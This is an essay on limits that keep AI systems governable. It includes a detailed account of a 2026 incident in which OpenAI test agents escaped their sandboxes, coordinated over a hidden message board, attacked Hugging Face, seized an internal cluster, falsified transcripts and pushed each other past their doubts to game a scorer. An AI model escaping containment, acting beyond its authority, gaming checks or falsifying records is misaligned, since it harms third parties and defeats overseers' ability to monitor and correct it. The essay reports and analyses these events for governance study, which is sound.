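# Limits on how far AI systems may expand, adapt or automate while remaining governable

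## What makes an AI system governable, and what a limit would restrict

An AI system is governable when people can observe what it does, correct it in time, stop it, and hold someone responsible for the outcome. Many proposals for limiting AI concern how capable a model may become, but an organisation can also lose control of a system that isn't becoming more capable. It may run more copies than its staff can watch, let the system keep learning after the tests that justified its release, or hand over decisions until no employee can explain them. Whether these kinds of growth should slow or stop when people lose control is an open question in AI governance.

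AI agents have made the question of limits practical. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database, with little human involvement at each step. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still has to decide whether to act on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone has reviewed it.

### The four abilities

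In February 2020, after fifteen months of consultation, the US military adopted five principles for AI, including "governable". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* says this principle commits the Department to building systems with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle covers observing, correcting and stopping systems, but it does not make anyone accountable for failures. Two other principles address accountability. Under "Responsible", personnel remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI, and "Traceable" calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

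The wording treats governability mostly as something engineers build into a machine. An off switch is indeed part of a machine. Whether anybody notices in time that they ought to press it depends on staffing, training, and how many other machines the same people are watching. So it makes more sense to define governability by what people can do:

- **Observe.** Overseers can get a true picture of what the system is doing, including whether it has stayed within its *authorised scope*, meaning the actions, targets and resources it has permission to use.
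- **Correct in time.** They can change the system's course before the harm is done. How long they have varies a great deal: a wrong refund can wait a week and a wrong drug dose can't.
- **Stop.** They can halt the system, including every copy of it and any work it has passed to other systems.
- **Hold someone answerable.** An identifiable party must explain the outcome to a body that can impose consequences. This is *accountability*.

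Accountability has more components than the other abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for it from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can see the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences if the justification is poor. These conditions presuppose *differentiation of agency*, the ability to tell whether an outcome was the act of a person or a machine, one agent or another, the delegator or the delegate. If a purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the fault may lie with that agent, with another agent that vouched for the supplier, or with the manager who set the spending cap. If the records can't separate these, the company can't tell whom to question about the loss.

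Even a weak system can fail on these counts. COMPAS, a statistical model that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Rost rates accountability for such sentencing tools as "strained" because trade secrets block inspection and no forum requires anyone to explain an error. Medical devices that use machine learning are somewhat more capable, yet Rost gives accountability for them the top rating because the US Food and Drug Administration can review the evidence and withdraw a product. These ratings suggest that governability does not simply fall as ability rises, but they are one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, and Rost concedes that they cannot separate the effect of capability from that of institutional design.

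Capability still matters, because oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate a system, and recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Rost expects this to weaken oversight most where overseers have to follow a system's reasoning, and less where they only need to intervene from outside, which would make stopping the least affected of the four abilities.

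### Expansion, adaptation and automation

*Expansion* is growth in a system's copies, permissions, connections or reach. For example, a shop might install an assistant to answer questions about delivery times. A year later, the same assistant might work for three hundred shops, issue refunds and place orders with suppliers. The underlying model may be identical, but a mistake that once would have annoyed a customer can now lead to wrong refunds or orders at many shops.

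An AI system's connections to other systems deserve as much attention as its number of copies. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI systems as complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce effects that nobody can predict from the parts alone. Damage to a few components can spread through linked networks, as when a power cut takes down internet service and that outage causes further power cuts. They expect AI systems in closed settings to pose less severe risks than well-connected ones. If they are right, ten copies of a system with access to a payment network could be harder to govern than a thousand copies without it.

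*Adaptation* is change in a system's behaviour after someone has tested or approved it. For example, an email provider's spam filter that learns from every message users mark as junk might pass its tests in spring but be blocking a school's newsletters by winter, though no employee decided that it should. The spring test results would no longer describe the filter in use. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue that research. Each approval would then apply to a system whose successor was already being built.

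*Automation* is the share of decisions made without a person deciding. For example, an office might let software approve expense claims under £50, then under £500, and then all of them. One cautious way to expand automation is *graduated autonomy*, which means granting independence in steps that each require evidence and can be reversed. It is easy to neglect keeping the steps reversible. If the office has dismissed everyone who knew how to check a claim, it can't return claims of £500 or more to human review.

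In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) describe automation as replacing human participation with algorithms wherever possible, and ask where people would still have reason to take part even if AI became highly capable. One of their answers is that some goals take shape only while people work on them, as when a writer works out what an essay is about by drafting it. Another is that people may need to authorise decisions they remain responsible for, as when a physician approves a treatment that an AI system recommends.

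That second answer comes close to the concern with governability but doesn't fully capture it. A physician who signs off twenty recommendations a day can probably read them. At four hundred a day, the signatures look the same, but the software is in effect making the decisions, and the physician, though still part of the process, no longer controls it.

### A limit that can move

A *governability limit* is the level of expansion, adaptation or automation beyond which one of the four abilities fails. The phrase is a working label rather than an established term. It names a governance condition, a fact about the relation between a system and the people overseeing it.

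If a company runs ten copies of a model under five supervisors, each supervisor watches two copies and has about four hours for each in an eight-hour day. If the company then runs a thousand copies under the same five people, the time per copy drops below two and a half minutes, and the supervisors go from reading the work to glancing at some of it. Any test of the model itself would give the same result before and after the change.

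The key measure is *oversight capacity*, or how much of a system's activity its overseers can examine well enough and soon enough to change the outcome. Better logs or an additional supervisor can raise it. It falls when experienced reviewers leave or start approving by habit, so a system can cross its governability limit even if the system itself doesn't change. The four abilities can also fail separately. For example, one command may stop a thousand copies as easily as ten, even long after supervisors can no longer tell when to give it.

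A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers safeguards or a halt when tests show that a model has reached it. Developers' safety policies rely on such thresholds. A model's score on these tests does not depend on how many people supervise it.

One way to raise a governability limit is to automate some of the oversight. Kolt and colleagues think that manual oversight may be ineffective at large scale and that automated oversight, despite its shortcomings, may become necessary. This probably helps, but the monitoring software needs governing too. If people cannot tell whether the monitor works, the company is using a second system it does not understand to supervise the first.

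Movable limits are also hard to write into rules. A regulator can cap the number of copies of a system, but the cap will be too loose or too tight as soon as oversight changes. The regulator can instead require overseers to keep up with the system, which is the right requirement but gives an inspector few things to measure.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, had described much of this worry by 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that a machine people have made must always remain open to their interference. The argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not more intelligent. People may understand what a machine did only after it has finished, so although they can criticise it in theory, "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

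Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the factory on any day of those six months, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but send back no signal of their position, so the patient cannot stand. He also anticipated adaptation, as the draughts programs of his day could outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours of training and practice.

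He drew two lessons. The first, which is close to a governability limit, was that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. The second was that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Much of the later work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, follows the second lesson.

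In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) argued that an enterprise which grows past a certain point "first frustrates the end for which it was originally designed" and then becomes a threat to society. Medicine was his main example. He wrote that around 1913 a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. By the mid-1950s, medicine had passed a second watershed and was creating new kinds of disease, including drug-resistant infections. Illich thought that past such a point no form of management, private or state, could make an enterprise serve its purpose.

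The weakness in Illich's account is how he located the two watersheds. For the 1913 watershed he gave a criterion, the fifty-fifty chance, that somebody could in principle check, but for the later one he listed harms and gave no measure of when they came to outweigh the benefits. He insisted that such scales must be identified but supplied no method for doing so. Anyone who wants to say how many agents are too many faces the same difficulty.

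David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why people tend to notice such limits late. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the dilemma from his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 its design was simple to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution. By 1980 the pollution was evident, but the design was hard to change because the car had become entrenched. Other technologies had grown up to depend on it, so changing one meant changing many.

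Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. He also favoured systems made up of many small units over those that depend on a few very large ones. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and if its future harms are unforeseeable, so is the amount worth spending on correction. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concluded that the advice works only if some prediction is possible, and that developers should include at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

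Croy's objection is a good one, but it applies less to AI agents than it did to cars. Some kinds of failure are already foreseeable, such as losing track of what a large number of agents have done. Acting before the evidence is complete may also be justified. Kolt and colleagues compare the situation to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good early, when least is known, and may do very little once the disease has spread.

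### How lost control could become catastrophic

If one company loses track of its purchasing software, the problem is limited to that company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such losses could add up to a permanent loss of control for humanity, even without a sudden leap in capability or AI systems plotting together.

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them because the systems need people to function. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second kind of influence more important,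 and easy to overlook because it has always been present. They note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century.

AI that can do most human work would remove the need for human labour. A firm that keeps strict human oversight would then be slower and more expensive than a rival that gives it up, so competition would reward the firms that give it up first. AI labour would in any case be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the proceeds on influencing the politicians and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them, which compounds people's loss of influence. Eventually, people would be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not even be able to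 secure their own survival. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

If the mechanism is right, keeping to governability limits is a collective action problem. Each firm that crosses its limit may be making a sensible business decision, and a firm that respects its limit while others cross theirs puts itself at a disadvantage.

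The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the premise that handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on every count. Such an AI could even increase people's effective control over their situation, in which case refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. The essay also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge. It offers a guess that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

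The point about delegation is a strong argument against any blanket restriction. People already hand over decisions they make badly, and a limit that blocked every such transfer would do harm. But responding to problems as they emerge assumes the very abilities in dispute. Somebody has to notice the problem while it can still be corrected, and Wiener's factory owner did not. Citizens with honest AI advisers might notice sooner than citizens do now, and they could vote or go to court. Voting would help only if it still counted in states that no longer depended on their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

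No evidence settles the odds. The tenfold figure is a guess, and the disempowerment argument is a series of plausible steps, most of them not yet observed at scale. Both sides still have a reason to keep handovers reversible, because little else will help if delegation goes badly, even though reversibility means giving up something if it goes well.

### Four questions for any limit

An incident, a company's release decision, a theorem and a statute have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

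1. **What is limited?** It might be the number of copies, the permissions they hold, the changes allowed after approval, the share of decisions without a person, or the capability of the model itself.
2. **How is it measured?** Copies are easy to count. Whether the supervisors still understand what the copies are doing is much harder to establish, and matters more.
3. **Who can enforce it?** A firm that sets its own limit can also lift it, and competition gives it a motive.
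4. **What happens when the system reaches it?** The answer may be a warning, a loss of permissions, a pause or a shutdown. If the answer is nothing, there is a measurement and no limit.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 principle restricts unintended behaviour in deployed AI systems, but not their number or reach. The Department enforces it internally, with its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as the focal point for putting the principles into practice. If a system behaves in unintended ways, the Department must be able to disengage or deactivate it. The announcement gives no figure for how much unintended behaviour is too much, or for how many systems one operator may run.

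## Too many agents to supervise: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI didn't discover that they were its own until a week after the attack ended. Outside investigators then needed extensive help from AI to work out roughly what had happened. People still disagree about how much the number of agents was to blame.

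### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company therefore ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

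Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways around it.

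OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of roughly ten a minute.

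The agents could divide up work through this message board. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed on parts of its assignments, so nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that started with it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own test results, because the findings would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

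The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined.

### What each delay reveals

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
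| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; rebuilding the service wipes the board |
| 8 July | Agents create a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

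The longest delay came before the attack. For about five weeks, some people at OpenAI had seen agents using a forbidden channel, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know. They fixed the faults they knew of and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board the day the rebuilt service came back. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For observation to work, the person who sees a problem evidently also has to recognise what it means and tell someone who can act.

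Eight more days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's alert. The company already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it had not turned them on for these tests. The alert concerned a different break-in. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that agents in a separate test had found keys that the first group left in shared storage and used them to take control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating this second break-in.

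As far as anyone has established, OpenAI did not stop the attack either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped at the same time, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, the day of its alert, so it could act fairly quickly once it had a reason to. Like Wiener's factory owner, it could stop the system but lacked the information to know when it should. Stopping the agents also did not end their work, because other agents could still use the keys they had collected.

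The attack was not attributed until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without being able to name a culprit. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but these records could show what the intruder did without identifying the company running it. Hugging Face might never have found out if OpenAI had not investigated or had kept quiet.

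The same thing has since happened to Indian organisations. India's cybersecurity agency disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had entered their live systems. Financial Express reports that the organisations had not noticed, and that the cases came to light because AI providers disclosed them. Victims cannot easily hold anyone accountable if they must rely on a developer's honesty to learn whose agents harmed them.

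### Which agent did what

On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Any agent that read the message could then use someone else's account, and the account's records would point to its owner rather than to the agent. The break-in also cannot be attributed to a single agent, because one found a weakness, another confirmed it, hundreds joined in, and yet another coordinated them.

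It was also unclear who had authorised what. One agent wrote in its chain of thought (the text a model produces as it reasons) that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Neither agent had the authority to approve an attack. Wijk and colleagues report one researcher's suggestion that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions so readily.

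The records were also flawed. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were all small tests. Most transcripts had gaps, and none gave the time of individual actions. The investigators could still usually trace a message to its author. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Tracing messages would presumably have been easier if the agents had used identifiers assigned by OpenAI instead of names they chose themselves.

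Someone with OpenAI's internal records could trace most of the agents' individual acts. Responsibility for the joint result was harder to divide, but that may not have mattered much here, since OpenAI ran all the agents and could answer for all of them. If five companies had run them, each could have blamed the others.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has had to answer to anyone. The inquiry was useful and unusually open, but OpenAI volunteered for it and agreed the questions with the investigators. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, points out that the investigators also did not examine how agents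 took over part of OpenAI's own systems, which he finds more worrying than the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had no power to impose consequences, the last of Bovens's three conditions for accountability.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents' effort seemed to go into finding out how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

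The agents had already worked out the "flag", the piece of data an agent submits to prove success. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, and they expected to fail that check. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how to get past it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

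OpenAI emphasizes agents searching online for solutions more, but it also describes agents that kept attacking because of what they expected from the scorer. So the two accounts differ less than their summaries suggest. Both call for some caution because the investigators relied on AI to read most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agents' motives may therefore look more innocent than they were.

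If the finding is right, the agents were not trying to escape human control. Where their reasoning mentioned falsifying records, they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI still lost track of them, so a safeguard that checked only for hostility towards humans would have targeted the wrong behaviour.

### Better isolation or fewer agents

One reading is that the number of agents hardly mattered. OpenAI connected supposedly isolated agents to a service that was not designed to keep its users apart, and it left its monitors off. A Lawfare podcast discusses the incident as a failure to contain agents during testing. On this view, OpenAI could repair the sandbox, turn on the monitors and run as many agents as before.

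OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it gave models the instructions and software setup of the public ChatGPT product, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But these are the company's own figures, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the monitors may not catch the next attack.

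The rival reading is that supervising a large group of agents is different from supervising the same agents working separately. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, singles out the agents' communication and their willingness to sacrifice their own results as the frightening parts. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but the investigation supports him on the facts. Some agents refused to take part, and others had doubts but went along when another agent urged them on. A supervisor who checked the agents one at a time could easily have missed what they were doing together.

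The investigation is probably the best evidence that human supervision could not keep up. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and more than thirty working years for all of them.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. They also made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

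The incident is good evidence that people cannot supervise agents on this scale without help from AI. It is much weaker evidence that supervision with AI help would fail, because OpenAI had not tried it on these tests. We also can't infer from it how many agents a properly monitored company could run.

The attack suggests that connections between agents matter more than their number. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the trouble came from the 1,200 or so that found each other. This fits the expectation of Kolt and colleagues that closed systems are less dangerous than connected ones. Isolation is therefore also a limit on expansion. But OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, and the agents still got out through flaws nobody knew about, so relying on isolation without monitoring looks unwise.

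### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano thinks the incident is a sign of something much worse. He helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, and he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Speaking for himself in the first of his Hinton Lectures, in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he described agents that cheated to get a good mark, tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face and took administrator control of the system running their test, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

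According to the introduction to the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that more capable models might pursue them at people's expense. He had told reporters in October that incidents like this one caused "very small-scale harms" but that harms from much more powerful systems might be irreversible, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

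*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when development starts to go wrong. The five weeks of unheeded warnings at OpenAI are a fair example.

One reply is that the missing parts are the ones that matter. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish report on the lecture, cautions that this is still not Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, and that no model tried to exterminate people. The finding on motive supports that caution, because agents that break into computers to pass a test have shown that they will break rules, but not that they would seek power over people.

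Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, goes further in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a September interview with Mounk. He calls extinction by AI a made-up risk that people take seriously because of science fiction, and says it is about as worrying as an alien landing. This isn't very persuasive, because a fear can come from science fiction and still be justified, and people have now watched agents break out of a test but have never seen aliens land.

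The weakest step in Christiano's argument is from a small incident to a large one. Nobody has observed agents moving from cheating on a test to resisting their overseers on this scale, and he says that any probability he gives is a subjective opinion. But one part of his case doesn't depend on that step. OpenAI failed to notice agents that were not particularly trying to hide from its staff, and agents that were trying would presumably be harder to detect.

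### The pauses in August and September

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the Hugging Face incident and, separately, the expected capabilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

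OpenAI also now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is close to a governability limit, because the pause depends on whether staff can rule out a real problem in time rather than on how capable the model is. The new measures OpenAI lists do not include a cap on the number of agents.

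The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models in which the models used tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

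OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that only OpenAI could judge. The pause has probably ended, at least in part. By 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Zvi's *AI #195* mentions among the week's new models. It could hardly have tested and released them without the kind of tool use it had suspended. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show when OpenAI lifted the pause, whether any of it remains, or which new safeguards OpenAI considered sufficient.

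## How a capability threshold differs from a governability limit: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. By the end of the month it had shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

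OpenAI based its decision on GPT-6 Astra on a capability threshold. It established what the model could do, then added the safeguards it thought a model of that ability needed. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it tended to do things nobody had permitted. The two decisions have more in common than they seem to, although the second looks more like a governability limit.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

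OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from threat models, accounts of how an AI system could lead to a particular severe harm. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such a harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or beyond repair. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

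OpenAI then sets levels of ability in each area. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger, while a "Critical" model would create an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

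In the next step, testing, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

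Deciding that these results reached the Critical level still took judgement. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule that level out. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened" systems, and competent testers could easily disagree about which systems count as hardened or how many are enough.

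Once a model is Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. For Astra, it wanted to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. It trained Astra to refuse more. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, which still leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers, and it added monitors that can stop a task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorised.

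In the last step, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to treat the safeguards as enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the similar wording of the High standard because it would fit any dangerous capability at any level. I think this identifies the weak point, which is that the test produces a score but the company that wants to release the model decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

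The rule on halting development leaves similar room for interpretation. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. After the August pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This may well have complied with the rule, because OpenAI was specifying safeguards while it was still working out which level the model had reached. But an outsider reading the framework beforehand would probably have expected more than a slowdown.

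### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar policies. The original idea was a set of if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

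Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay its most capable models only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence of a significant lead or when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

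Anthropic (2026) also gives as a reason that thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

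A threshold for AI research had the same problem. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic had to clarify that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

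Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave a company a reason to avoid declaring that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. They criticized the change at first but came to prefer openness about constraints to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, which a published risk report is not. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word.

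The collective action argument is serious, but OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against its strongest version. OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical, delayed parts of its development, and later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, while competing with Anthropic and Google. However, these delays were short and the Hugging Face incident had put OpenAI under unusual pressure, so they don't show whether a company would accept a year-long pause. If Anthropic is right that a company couldn't, governability limits that companies set for themselves would have the same weakness. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments. California, New York and the EU have started to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but OpenAI still chose its own levels and judged for itself whether Astra had reached them.

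### Measuring whether a model stays in scope

Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that can break into a bank won't necessarily try to. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its propensity. Testers measure propensity by giving a model a task, setting boundaries, and counting how often the model crosses them.

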